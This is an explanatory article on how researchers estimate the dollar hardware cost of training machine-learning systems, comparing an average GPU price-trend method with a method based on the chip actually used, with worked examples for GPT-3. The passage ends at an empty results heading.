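# Estimating what it cost to train a machine-learning system: average hardware price trends against the price of the chips used

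## How is the computing cost of a training run worked out?

The training cost of a machine-learning system is what its developer spends to produce it, and for large systems much of that money goes on computer chips. Training means feeding data through a model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the output improves. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produced the published version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved.

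Outsiders can often estimate the training compute of a published system, because research papers tend to describe the model and its data. The cost is harder to find. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found very few developers who had published both the computing resources they used and the total cost. People still want the dollar figure, because a FLOP count doesn't show how much a developer was willing to spend on one system or who else could afford to do the same.

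Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) estimates the dollar cost of training 124 systems, published between 2009 and 2022, from the compute they used. It applies the same formula twice, once with the average price trend of all graphics processors and once with the reported price of the particular chip that trained each system. Using the particular chip's price gives estimates about twice as high.

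### What the figure covers

Cottier estimated the hardware cost of the final training run, meaning the share of the chips' purchase price attributable to the one run that produced the published system. The estimate excludes the computing used for experiments and failed runs, for collecting and preparing data, for adapting the finished model to particular products, and for answering users' requests. It also excludes the pay of researchers, engineers and support staff, the upkeep of machines and software, the switches and cables that connect the chips, and electricity. Cottier justified leaving out electricity with a single example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for which power came to roughly a fifth of the hardware cost.

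Cottier's estimates cover only the final training run, mainly because of the data available. Cottier took the compute figures from the database behind Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). That database counts only final runs because papers generally do not mention the computing used for anything else.

Cottier and colleagues later estimated the development costs beyond the final training run for GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a few clues, such as a remark by OPT-175B's developers that the whole project cost roughly twice as much as the largest run. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost, counting company shares as pay.

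Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at whole companies and found that the final run took an even smaller share. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up about 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the estimate is about 10%, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. These shares seem lower than a multiplier of 2.2 would suggest, but a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu also measured spending in dollars rather than FLOP, which gives experiments a larger share because they leave chips idle more often. By either measure, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to what a developer had to spend to produce the model.

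Chips are only part of the hardware cost, even for the final run. In the 2024 breakdown of hardware and energy costs for frontier models, chips account for 44% on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. Cottier's 2023 figures cover only the chips.

### Amortised cost and acquisition cost

The full price of the hardware is the acquisition cost. Estimators usually charge only a share of it, the amortised cost, to one model. A developer who buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so charging the full price would overstate what the model cost.

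For GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the training run, including energy, was $40 million. They spread the hardware price according to the chips' loss of market value, whereas Cottier's earlier study had spread it evenly over a fixed period. Across the models they examined, buying the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as the share they charged to the run.

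The amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model can earn back what was spent on it, because the same chips go on to train and run other models. To judge who can enter the field, one needs the acquisition cost, since a newcomer has to raise that capital, or rent chips from a company that has, before training can begin. The quoted "training cost" of GPT-4 can differ by a factor of twenty depending on which figure is used.

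### Chips, speeds and prices

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip originally designed for drawing images. Drawing requires many small, independent calculations, so a GPU does many of them at once. Training a neural network requires the same kind of work. NVIDIA sells consumer GPUs for gaming and, at a large premium, data-centre GPUs for servers, such as the V100, the A100 and the H100. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit, or TPU. As of 2024, Google had rented some TPUs to outside customers but had never sold any, so they had no purchase price.

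Manufacturers state a peak speed for each chip in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A chip has several peak speeds because it handles short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. The V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers in its fastest mode. Cottier used the highest peak speed for each chip, which lowers the cost estimate.

Training runs well below a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives several reasons: memory often delivers data more slowly than the chip can process it, moving data between chips in a cluster adds further delays, and not every workload divides neatly among a processor's cores. The share of peak speed that training achieves is called the utilisation. At a utilisation of 30%, a V100 performs 37.5 trillion useful operations a second.

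Dividing a chip's peak speed by its purchase price gives its price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. Here the word "price" needs care, since estimators work with three different sums:

- A reported price is a purchase price from the press, a shop listing or an expert estimate. NVIDIA publishes no suggested prices for data-centre GPUs, so the figures that Cottier labelled "actual hardware prices" are reported prices too.
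- A rental price is what a cloud provider charges for one chip for one hour. It covers electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit as well as the chip.
- A negotiated price is what a large buyer agrees in private with a chip maker or cloud provider. Outsiders seldom see it, although Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for a few custom quotes and found that the real price can be substantially lower than the public one.

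Cottier's formula uses reported purchase prices. The study accounts for negotiated prices only through a correction, which is a guess at how far the reported prices exceed what large buyers paid.

### Estimating the computation

The calculation starts from training compute, which is usually also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the group's model database, describes two main ways to estimate training compute.

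One is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then sends the error back through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. The sum gives a rule of thumb:

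training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data several times, the calculation includes every pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only the active parameters.

The original Transformer, the 2017 network that today's language models descend from, shows how rough the rule is. It had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The rule gives about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, which hold about 62 million parameters but need almost no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

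The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI stated that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one V100 chip running for one day. At 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

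Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Developers may also leave out the number format. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the format, and this omission alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four. When a developer publishes almost nothing, researchers can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know, or rely on second-hand reports. The figure for GPT-4 is based on such reports, and Epoch AI grades it "speculative", its label for estimates that could be about 31 times too high or too low.

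### From computation to dollars

The simplest account of hardware cost does not involve FLOP at all. A developer buys some chips, uses each of them for a certain period before replacing it, and spends part of that period on the run in question:

hardware cost = (training time / replacement time) × number of chips × price per chip

The replacement time is the period of use over which the estimator spreads the hardware's purchase price. If a run takes up a tenth of that period, a tenth of the price counts toward its cost.

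Cottier considered this the better model because it stays close to what a developer pays for and needs few uncertain inputs. But papers often leave out the training time and the number of chips. Cottier found the type of hardware for only 78 of the 124 systems, though he lacked the time to search the publications for the last 30 on the list. The Epoch AI database made training compute available more often, so Cottier reworked the calculation to start from FLOP.

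The rebuilt version asks how much computation one dollar of hardware delivers before the chip goes out of use. Price-performance gives the peak speed that a dollar buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying by utilisation, a plain fraction without a unit, turns peak speed into achieved speed. Multiplying by the replacement time in seconds turns speed into a total amount of work, in FLOP per dollar. The cost of a run is its training compute divided by that amount:

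hardware cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × replacement time)

The formula's units are consistent. In the denominator, multiplying price-performance (FLOP per second per dollar) by the replacement time (seconds) gives FLOP per dollar. Dividing the training run's FLOP by this gives a cost in dollars.

Although the number of chips and the length of the run have vanished, the formula still amounts to the simple account above. Dividing training compute by the speed that one chip achieves gives the chip time of the run, usually expressed in chip-hours. Dividing the price of a chip by its replacement time in hours gives the share of the price that falls on each hour of use. The product is the hardware cost:

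hardware cost = chip-hours × (price per chip / replacement time in hours)

For the V100, Epoch AI used a price of about $9,030. Spread over two years of continuous use, or 17,520 hours, that comes to about $0.52 per hour. The rental method uses the same formula but replaces this hourly figure with a cloud provider's hourly charge. Denain and Wu used the rental method in 2026, with a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

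Starting from FLOP let Cottier include all 124 systems from 2009 onwards for which the database had a compute figure. These are "milestone" systems rather than a random sample. To qualify, a paper had to report experiments and advance the state of the art, and the system had to be notable, for instance for having more than 1,000 citations or for its historical importance. All costs are in 2020 dollars. Cottier could apply the average price trend to every system, but could use the price of the particular chip only for the 48 systems traced to NVIDIA GPUs. At least 25 of the others had used TPUs, for which the study had no price data.

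Price-performance is the one term that differs between the two methods. Training compute is the same in both, and so are the two constants.

### Where the constants come from

Cottier set utilisation at 35% and the replacement time at two years for every system. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had used the same values in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. The essay *Transformative AI and Compute*, which examines the computing side of that forecast, gives Cotra's utilisation figure as about one third.

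Cottier's 35% is the average of the two rates that Epoch AI's guide recommends, 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The rates in the guide vary widely around that figure. GPT-3 reached about 25%, Google's GShard 39% and Google's LaMDA 56.5%. A team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that worked hard on efficiency got between 43% and 52% for large language models. For systems of that period, 35% is a sensible middle value, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 for any one of them.

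More recent sources don't agree on a single rate either. Epoch AI's current documentation treats 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs on many chips. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main training of the Chinese models, reasoning that the H800 chips have the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and connections. They assumed even lower rates for reinforcement learning, a later stage where much of the computing goes into generating answers for the model to learn from.

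Combining the 35% with the compute database can cause a less obvious error. If a compute figure was estimated from chip time, the chip time was multiplied by an assumed utilisation rate. Dividing by the same rate returns the original chip time, so a wrong guess doesn't affect the cost. But the researchers behind the 2022 database wrote that they often assumed 10% when they worked from chip time. Dividing such a figure by 35% returns less than a third of the chip-hours that the developer reported, which makes the cost too low by the same factor. Figures that came from counting operations don't have this problem, but it is unclear how many of the 124 systems are affected.

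The replacement time is more a convention than a measurement. NVIDIA seems to release new data-centre GPUs roughly every two years, which makes two years of use plausible, but Cottier regarded anything from one to four years as reasonable. *Current FLOPS prices* (AI Impacts, 2015), an earlier calculation of the same kind, uses three years, which would lower all of Cottier's estimates by a third.

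Two years here means two years of continuous use. If a developer replaces its chips after two calendar years but leaves them idle half the time, the purchase cost per hour of use is twice what it would be with continuous use.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using chips that cost $10,000 each and have a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By the rule of thumb, the training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

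The price-performance is 10¹⁴ / 10,000 = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. At 35% utilisation, a dollar of hardware achieves 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Over two years of use, or about 63 million seconds, that comes to about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing the training run's 3 × 10²³ FLOP by 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives a hardware cost of about $1.36 million.

Counting chip-hours gives the same cost. One chip achieves 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the run needs about 2.38 million chip-hours. Spreading the chip's $10,000 price over 17,520 hours gives $0.57 per chip-hour, for a total of $1.36 million. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about 99 days and the acquisition cost would be $10 million. With 2,000 chips, it would take half as long, provided utilisation held up. The acquisition cost would double to $20 million, but the amortised cost would not change.

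Changing the constants changes the result in simple proportion:

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Share of price per hour | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, two years | 2.38 million | $0.57 | $1.36 million |
| 17.5% utilisation, two years | 4.76 million | $0.57 | $2.72 million |
| 35% utilisation, one year | 2.38 million | $1.14 | $2.72 million |
| 35% utilisation, three years | 2.38 million | $0.38 | $0.91 million |

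Halving the utilisation doubles the hours that the run needs, and halving the replacement time doubles the charge for each hour. Either change doubles the estimate for every system in the data set.

Changing the assumed utilisation by the same factor for every system does not affect the growth rate of costs. Suppose a second system, published a year later, costs three times as much as the first under the original assumptions, or $4.08 million. Halving the utilisation raises the two costs to $2.72 million and $8.16 million, and the second system is still three times as expensive. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, every point moves up by the same amount, so the slope of the trend line stays the same. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI therefore puts more trust in the growth of costs than in the dollar figure for any one system.

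This holds only if the true values do not drift over time. Utilisation may have risen a little. In a later analysis, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend. If utilisation had doubled over ten years, assuming a constant 35% would overstate the growth of costs by 0.03 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Cottier estimated that costs grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

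## How does the method based on the average price trend work?

The trend method takes price-performance from a line that two researchers had fitted to data on several hundred GPUs the year before. Cottier could therefore estimate a system's training cost from its training compute and publication date, without finding out which chips had trained it.

### Building the line

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the trend line in 2022. They did not trust earlier estimates of how long GPU price-performance takes to double, which ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because the data sets were small. They merged a list of 223 GPU models from the research organisation Median Group with a list of 413 from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues, then removed duplicates and product variants with the same specifications. They also dropped every card from before 2006, because most had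 no stated speed in FLOP/s and they predate the features that let programmers use a GPU for general computing. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021.

For each model they divided the peak speed with 32-bit numbers by the price, adjusted for inflation. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the results:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × year

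A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor every year. The slope b was 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, which is annual growth of about 32%. Dividing 0.301, the logarithm of two, by the unrounded slope gives a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. At that rate, a dollar buys ten times as much speed after 8.17 years.

The interval is narrow because 470 points are enough to estimate the slope precisely. It describes the average trend, and a single GPU can lie far from that trend. In the comments on the forum version, *Trends in GPU price performance*, one reader noted that the points scatter over more than a factor of ten and asked what use three significant figures were. The scatter has little effect on the estimated slope, but it matters for costing a training run because a developer buys a particular chip model, not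 the average one.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also checked whether the 470 GPU models with a known price were a biased sample. They had speeds for 1,848 GPU models in all, most without a price. Speed grew at nearly the same rate in the larger group, although the GPUs with a known price tended to be faster.

### Which GPUs to average

The 470 models include many gaming cards that nobody used to train a notable system, so a narrower group might give a better trend line. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried fitting the line to two narrower groups.

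Among the 26 GPU models in the data that developers commonly used for machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. This was faster than for GPUs as a whole, but the interval was wide, at 1.54 to 3.13 years. For the 57 models that had the best price-performance in a given month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, with an interval of 2.54 to 3.52, which is significantly slower than the overall trend.

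They preferred the overall figure because the difference between machine-learning GPUs and the rest was not statistically significant, and they suspected that part of it had nothing to do with better hardware. The older machine-learning GPUs had average price-performance, while the latest were among the best. If laboratories had become more selective about what they bought, the price-performance of their chips would rise faster than the technology improved.

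That is a good reason if the aim is to measure progress in hardware. It is less convincing for the cost of training, because a laboratory that switches to better-value chips pays less for each FLOP. The choice hardly affects the estimated growth of costs. The machine-learning GPUs improved by 0.146 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.122 for all GPUs, so using their slope would lower the estimated growth of training costs by about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. Raising or lowering the whole line, however, would change every cost estimate in proportion.

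### GPT-3 by the trend method

Cottier took the trend line's value on the exact date the developer published the system and put that value into the cost formula.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as OpenAI's figure of 3.14 × 10²³.

In 2017 the line stood at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, roughly one doubling time later, so the value to use is about 2 × 10¹⁰. With 35% utilisation and a replacement time of two years, or 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, one dollar of hardware delivers

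(2 × 10¹⁰) × 0.35 × (6.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Dividing 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives about $710,000. Cottier's rounded figure is $700,000.

The calculation includes no information about the V100 chips that OpenAI used. Any other system with the same training compute and publication date would get the same cost estimate, whether its developer had used gaming cards or Google's TPUs.

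### Results for 124 systems

Cottier repeated the calculation for all 124 systems and fitted a line to the logarithms of the costs. The costs grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year (90% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.57), slightly more than tripling each year. The fitted cost of an average milestone system rises from $0.02 in June 2009 to $80,000 in July 2022.

Cottier estimated the interval with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from the list of systems, with repeats allowed, and fitting a line to each. Cottier also multiplied the compute figures in every sample by random factors between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in them, but this moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.01. The price line stayed the same in every sample. Including its uncertainty would shift the growth rate by only about 0.01 in either direction.

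The average milestone system is cheap compared with the largest ones, so Cottier looked separately at 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Their fitted cost rose from $30,000 in October 2015 to $1 million in June 2022. It grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6-fold) a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude.

Much of the difference seems to come from a few early outliers, whose high costs flatten the trend line. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million to train, thousands of times the fitted cost of an average system at that date. No system in the data exceeded it for about four years, until the language models Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, and Google's PaLM, at $3.2 million. The full data set shows the same effect. Costs grew by 0.44 orders of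 magnitude a year from September 2015 onwards, but by 0.58 a year from 20 October 2017, just after the last AlphaGo system.

Cottier nevertheless thought the slower growth of large-scale systems was real, but pointed out that it could not stay so far below the overall rate for long, because the average system would soon cost more than the largest ones. The two fitted lines would meet around 2026. More recent evidence goes against the slow rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, or about 0.54 orders of magnitude.

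### Compute growth minus price-performance growth

The growth rate of 0.51 can be predicted without costing a single system. Taking logarithms of the cost formula turns the division into a subtraction:

log(cost) = log(training compute) − log(price-performance) − constant

The constant contains utilisation and the replacement time, which are the same for every system. Under the trend method, the logarithm of price-performance is itself a straight line in time. Subtracting it from the logarithm of compute lowers the slope by exactly the slope of that line:

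growth of cost = growth of compute − growth of price-performance

The 2022 study of compute trends found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, which is 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting 0.12 for price-performance gives a growth in cost of 0.53. Cottier's figure is 0.51, and the difference probably comes from the choice of systems, since the earlier figure is based on 98 systems and leaves out some with unusually low compute. Within a single data set the subtraction is exact, so compute must have grown by about 0.63 orders of magnitude a year among Cottier's 124 systems.

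The trend method's cost estimates depend only on training compute and the average hardware price trend. If two systems came out on the same day and one used ten times the compute, its estimated cost is ten times as high. The systems that set records for estimated cost are mostly the same ones that set records for compute. They would differ only if compute records grew so slowly that falling hardware prices cancelled the increase.

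### What the method gains and what it assumes

The trend method gives steadier results because it uses 124 systems instead of 48. Cottier refitted the line over three shorter periods and got growth rates between 0.44 and 0.58, with intervals that mostly overlap. Cottier therefore trusted the trend method more for estimating growth, but thought the chip-price method was more accurate for individual systems.

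The method relies on assumptions that Cottier acknowledged are unrealistic, including that developers buy their chips on the day they publish. They actually buy them before training starts, perhaps months or years earlier, when a dollar bought less computing power. GPT-3 was trained on V100s, which NVIDIA released in 2017. At the trend line's 2017 value, about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, GPT-3 would have cost $1.4 million instead of $700,000. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI may have bought its chips well after their release. But any realistic delay between purchase and publication raises the estimate, and a delay of one year raises it by about a third.

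The trend method can give odd results, as it does for Minerva, Google's model for mathematical problems. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further, with about 8% more compute, and published it less than three months after PaLM. Most of Minerva's training compute had therefore been used by the time PaLM appeared, but the method prices all of it at Minerva's later date, when the trend line was about 7% higher. This assumed progress in hardware offsets nearly all of the extra training, so the estimate for Minerva is $3.27 million, barely more than the $3.2 million for PaLM.

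The method also assumes smooth progress. The trend line rises every day, but new chips arrive at irregular intervals, and between releases a developer can only choose from what is on sale. Suppose two laboratories train systems of the same size on the same model of GPU and publish two years apart. The line rises by about 76% in that time, so the later system appears to cost 43% less. The price of the GPU may have fallen in the meantime, but the method provides no way to check.

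The method also assumes that developers train on an average GPU. Most of the largest systems are trained on data-centre chips, which tend to offer fewer FLOP/s per dollar than gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that GPUs used for machine learning have historically had lower price-performance than other GPUs, although its 32-bit measure puts them at a disadvantage. Some of the most expensive systems in the data, including AlphaGo Zero and PaLM, were trained on TPUs, so the method estimates the cost of hardware that their developers did not use.

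These errors, like a wrong guess at utilisation, distort the growth rate only if they change over time, for instance if developers gradually moved from poor-value chips to good-value ones.

### Later estimates of the slope

Researchers have measured the slope several times since 2022, mostly for narrower groups of chips. Epoch AI's 2023 study again found a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general, but 2.1 years (interval 1.6 to 2.9) for 33 chips used in machine learning, which is growth of 39% a year. To include TPUs, the study estimated their prices from Google's rental prices, assuming a profit margin of 40%.

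Epoch AI gave a lower rate for its database of machine-learning hardware, with leading AI chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. The definition of price also varies. In one comparison of leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete NVIDIA server with eight GPUs by eight, so the result includes server and networking costs that a bare chip price leaves out.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looked only at the chips that matter most for AI, using data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Release prices rose by 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years, and the price of each year's fastest GPU rose by 22.7% a year. Speed rose much faster than price, so performance per dollar improved by 31.3% a year with 32-bit numbers and by 40.8% with 16-bit numbers.

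The 32-bit rate is very close to the 32% of the 2022 line, but the two are not quite comparable because Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. Doing so would make their rates somewhat higher. The 16-bit rate includes a jump that may not recur. NVIDIA's early chips had no 16-bit hardware, so the study used their 32-bit speed, and later chips with 16-bit hardware and specialised matrix units raised performance roughly tenfold. Prices were the weakest part of the data, and Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find a reliable price.

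All of these studies count each chip model once, however many units the maker sold. Epoch AI's newest series weights chip models by sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard used this growth rate as its headline figure in November 2026.

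The sales-weighted rate is closer to what buyers experience, because chips that few people bought have little influence on it. But it covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because most of the rise came late.

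| Trend | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32% | 0.12 | 2.5 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 0.15 | 2.1 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, best GPUs of each month | 26% | 0.10 | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 39% | 0.14 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, leading AI chips | 30% | 0.11 | 2.6 years |
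| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 0.12 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 0.15 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 49% | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

The revisions make little difference to estimated cost growth for the years Cottier studied. With compute growing by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, the slopes from the longer series in the table imply that cost grew by 0.48 to 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, which is within the original interval. The sales-weighted rate starts after the last of the 124 systems, so it doesn't apply to them.

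The growth rate matters more to anyone who applies the 2022 line to a recent system. If price-performance grows by 49% a year and the estimator assumes 32%, the estimated cost rises by about 13% a year relative to the true cost, and is about 80% too high after five years. The faster rate may not last, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because much of the recent progress came from shorter number formats and from joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU, and they expect such gains to shrink.

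## How does the method based on the chip actually used work?

The chip-price method replaces the trend line with the price-performance of the chip that trained the system. The estimator finds out which chip the developer used, looks for a published price and divides the chip's peak speed by that price. The result goes into the same cost formula, with the same 35% utilisation and two years of use.

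This method gives the same estimated cost to two systems that used the same amount of compute on the same model of GPU, whatever their publication dates. If a laboratory trains on an old chip, the release of newer chips doesn't lower the estimate.

### Finding the chip and its price

Cottier looked for the chip in the publication that introduced each system and spent about two minutes on each search. The search terms included "GPU", "TPU", "processor", the names of chip makers and, where they seemed likely, particular chip models such as "V100". For example, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI trained it on V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

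Prices are harder to find, because NVIDIA has no public price list for data-centre GPUs. Cottier assumed that its customers also sign agreements not to disclose what they pay. He relied on press releases, news articles and expert estimates. One source was a 2022 article in The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, whose staff had checked what sellers were charging for each generation of NVIDIA chips. Cottier generally used the price dated closest to a chip's release, provided the source seemed credible. When several sources covered the same chip, he picked one price instead of averaging them, since they were usually similar.

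These are reported prices, not negotiated ones. OpenAI or Microsoft probably paid less than the $9,030 that Cottier used for a V100.

Even a reported price depends on when someone checked it. The Next Platform found that several server makers first sold one version of the A100 for $10,000, but shortages soon pushed the price to $15,000. Its price charts show each year's highest price. Using $15,000 instead of $10,000 would raise the estimated cost of every system that used the chip by 50%. Before the H100 went on sale, a Japanese reseller listed one version at the equivalent of $32,995, while The Next Platform considered about $17,500 reasonable. Cottier allowed for prices being wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

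A price from around the release date may also be too high for a developer who bought the chip later. Cottier checked how the prices of six NVIDIA data-centre GPUs had changed two years after release. The K80 had fallen by about 20%, the K40 and A100 by 15% and the K20 by 10%, while the P100 had not changed and the V100 had risen by about 20%. On average, prices had fallen by 7%. If old chips had lost value as fast as the price-performance trend improved, their prices would have fallen by 43%. Cottier took the middle of these two figures and guessed that the estimates were 25% too high for this reason, but did not apply this correction to the published results. The observed prices seem a better guide than the trend, although a chip shortage around 2020 had raised the prices of the V100 and A100.

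Finding a price has not become much easier since then. Epoch AI still uses news coverage and price archives to fill in release prices in its hardware database. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, then explained that prices would vary because the company would not sell just the chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* adds that NVIDIA's website offered only complete systems. An estimator has to get a chip price by dividing the price of a whole system, which includes much more than GPUs.

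### GPT-3 by the chip-price method

The V100 has several peak speeds, even in its fastest mode. NVIDIA (2019) lists 112 trillion FLOP/s in its data sheet for the version that fits an ordinary expansion slot, called PCIe, and 125 trillion for the SXM2 version, which has faster links to other chips. Cottier used the PCIe figure and a price of $9,030 in 2020 dollars:

(1.12 × 10¹⁴) / 9,030 ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar

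With 35% utilisation and two years of use, one dollar of hardware delivers

(1.24 × 10¹⁰) × 0.35 × (6.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. At $0.52 per chip-hour, the hardware cost is about $1.15 million. Cottier gives $1.1 million, compared with $700,000 by the trend method.

The estimated cost depends heavily on which peak speed the estimator uses. With 32-bit numbers, the PCIe version reaches only 14 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of its top speed. Using that figure in the formula without changing the utilisation would give a cost of about $9.2 million. The trend line is based on 32-bit speeds throughout, so the two methods measure speed differently.

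The estimate also depends on which version of the V100 OpenAI used. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the GPT-3 chips had a power rating of 300 watts. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 300 watts for the SXM2 version and 250 watts for the PCIe version, so OpenAI probably used the SXM2, which was faster and more expensive. Cottier and colleagues later found a price of $11,458 for an SXM2 model in May 2018. With that price and a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the estimate rises to about $1.3 million before adjusting for inflation.

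The assumed utilisation causes a larger error. Patterson and colleagues report that OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per V100 during training, which is 20% of the SXM2 version's peak or 22% of the PCIe version's. By their figures, the run used 10,000 chips for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours, about 60% more than Cottier's formula implies. At $0.52 per chip-hour, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.8 million. Buying the 10,000 chips at the reported price would have cost about $90 million.

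For GPT-3, correcting the utilisation raises the estimate about as much as switching from the average GPU to the V100 did. Knowing which chip was used improves one term of the formula, but the other terms remain just as uncertain.

### The systems that dropped out

The chip-price method covers only the 48 systems trained on NVIDIA GPUs. Of the 76 excluded systems, 30 used other hardware, mostly TPUs, and Cottier did not identify the hardware used for the other 46. The TPU systems include PaLM and the AlphaGo programs, which are among the most expensive in the full data set.

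The 46 systems with unidentified hardware are not a random selection. Cottier skipped the publications of the last 30 systems on the list for one of three reasons: the system came from Google and had probably used TPUs, it came from a Chinese developer and was less likely to have used chips with known prices, or it was less notable. We can therefore learn little about Google's largest projects from the remaining 48 systems, and probably too little about Chinese ones.

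### Results for 48 systems

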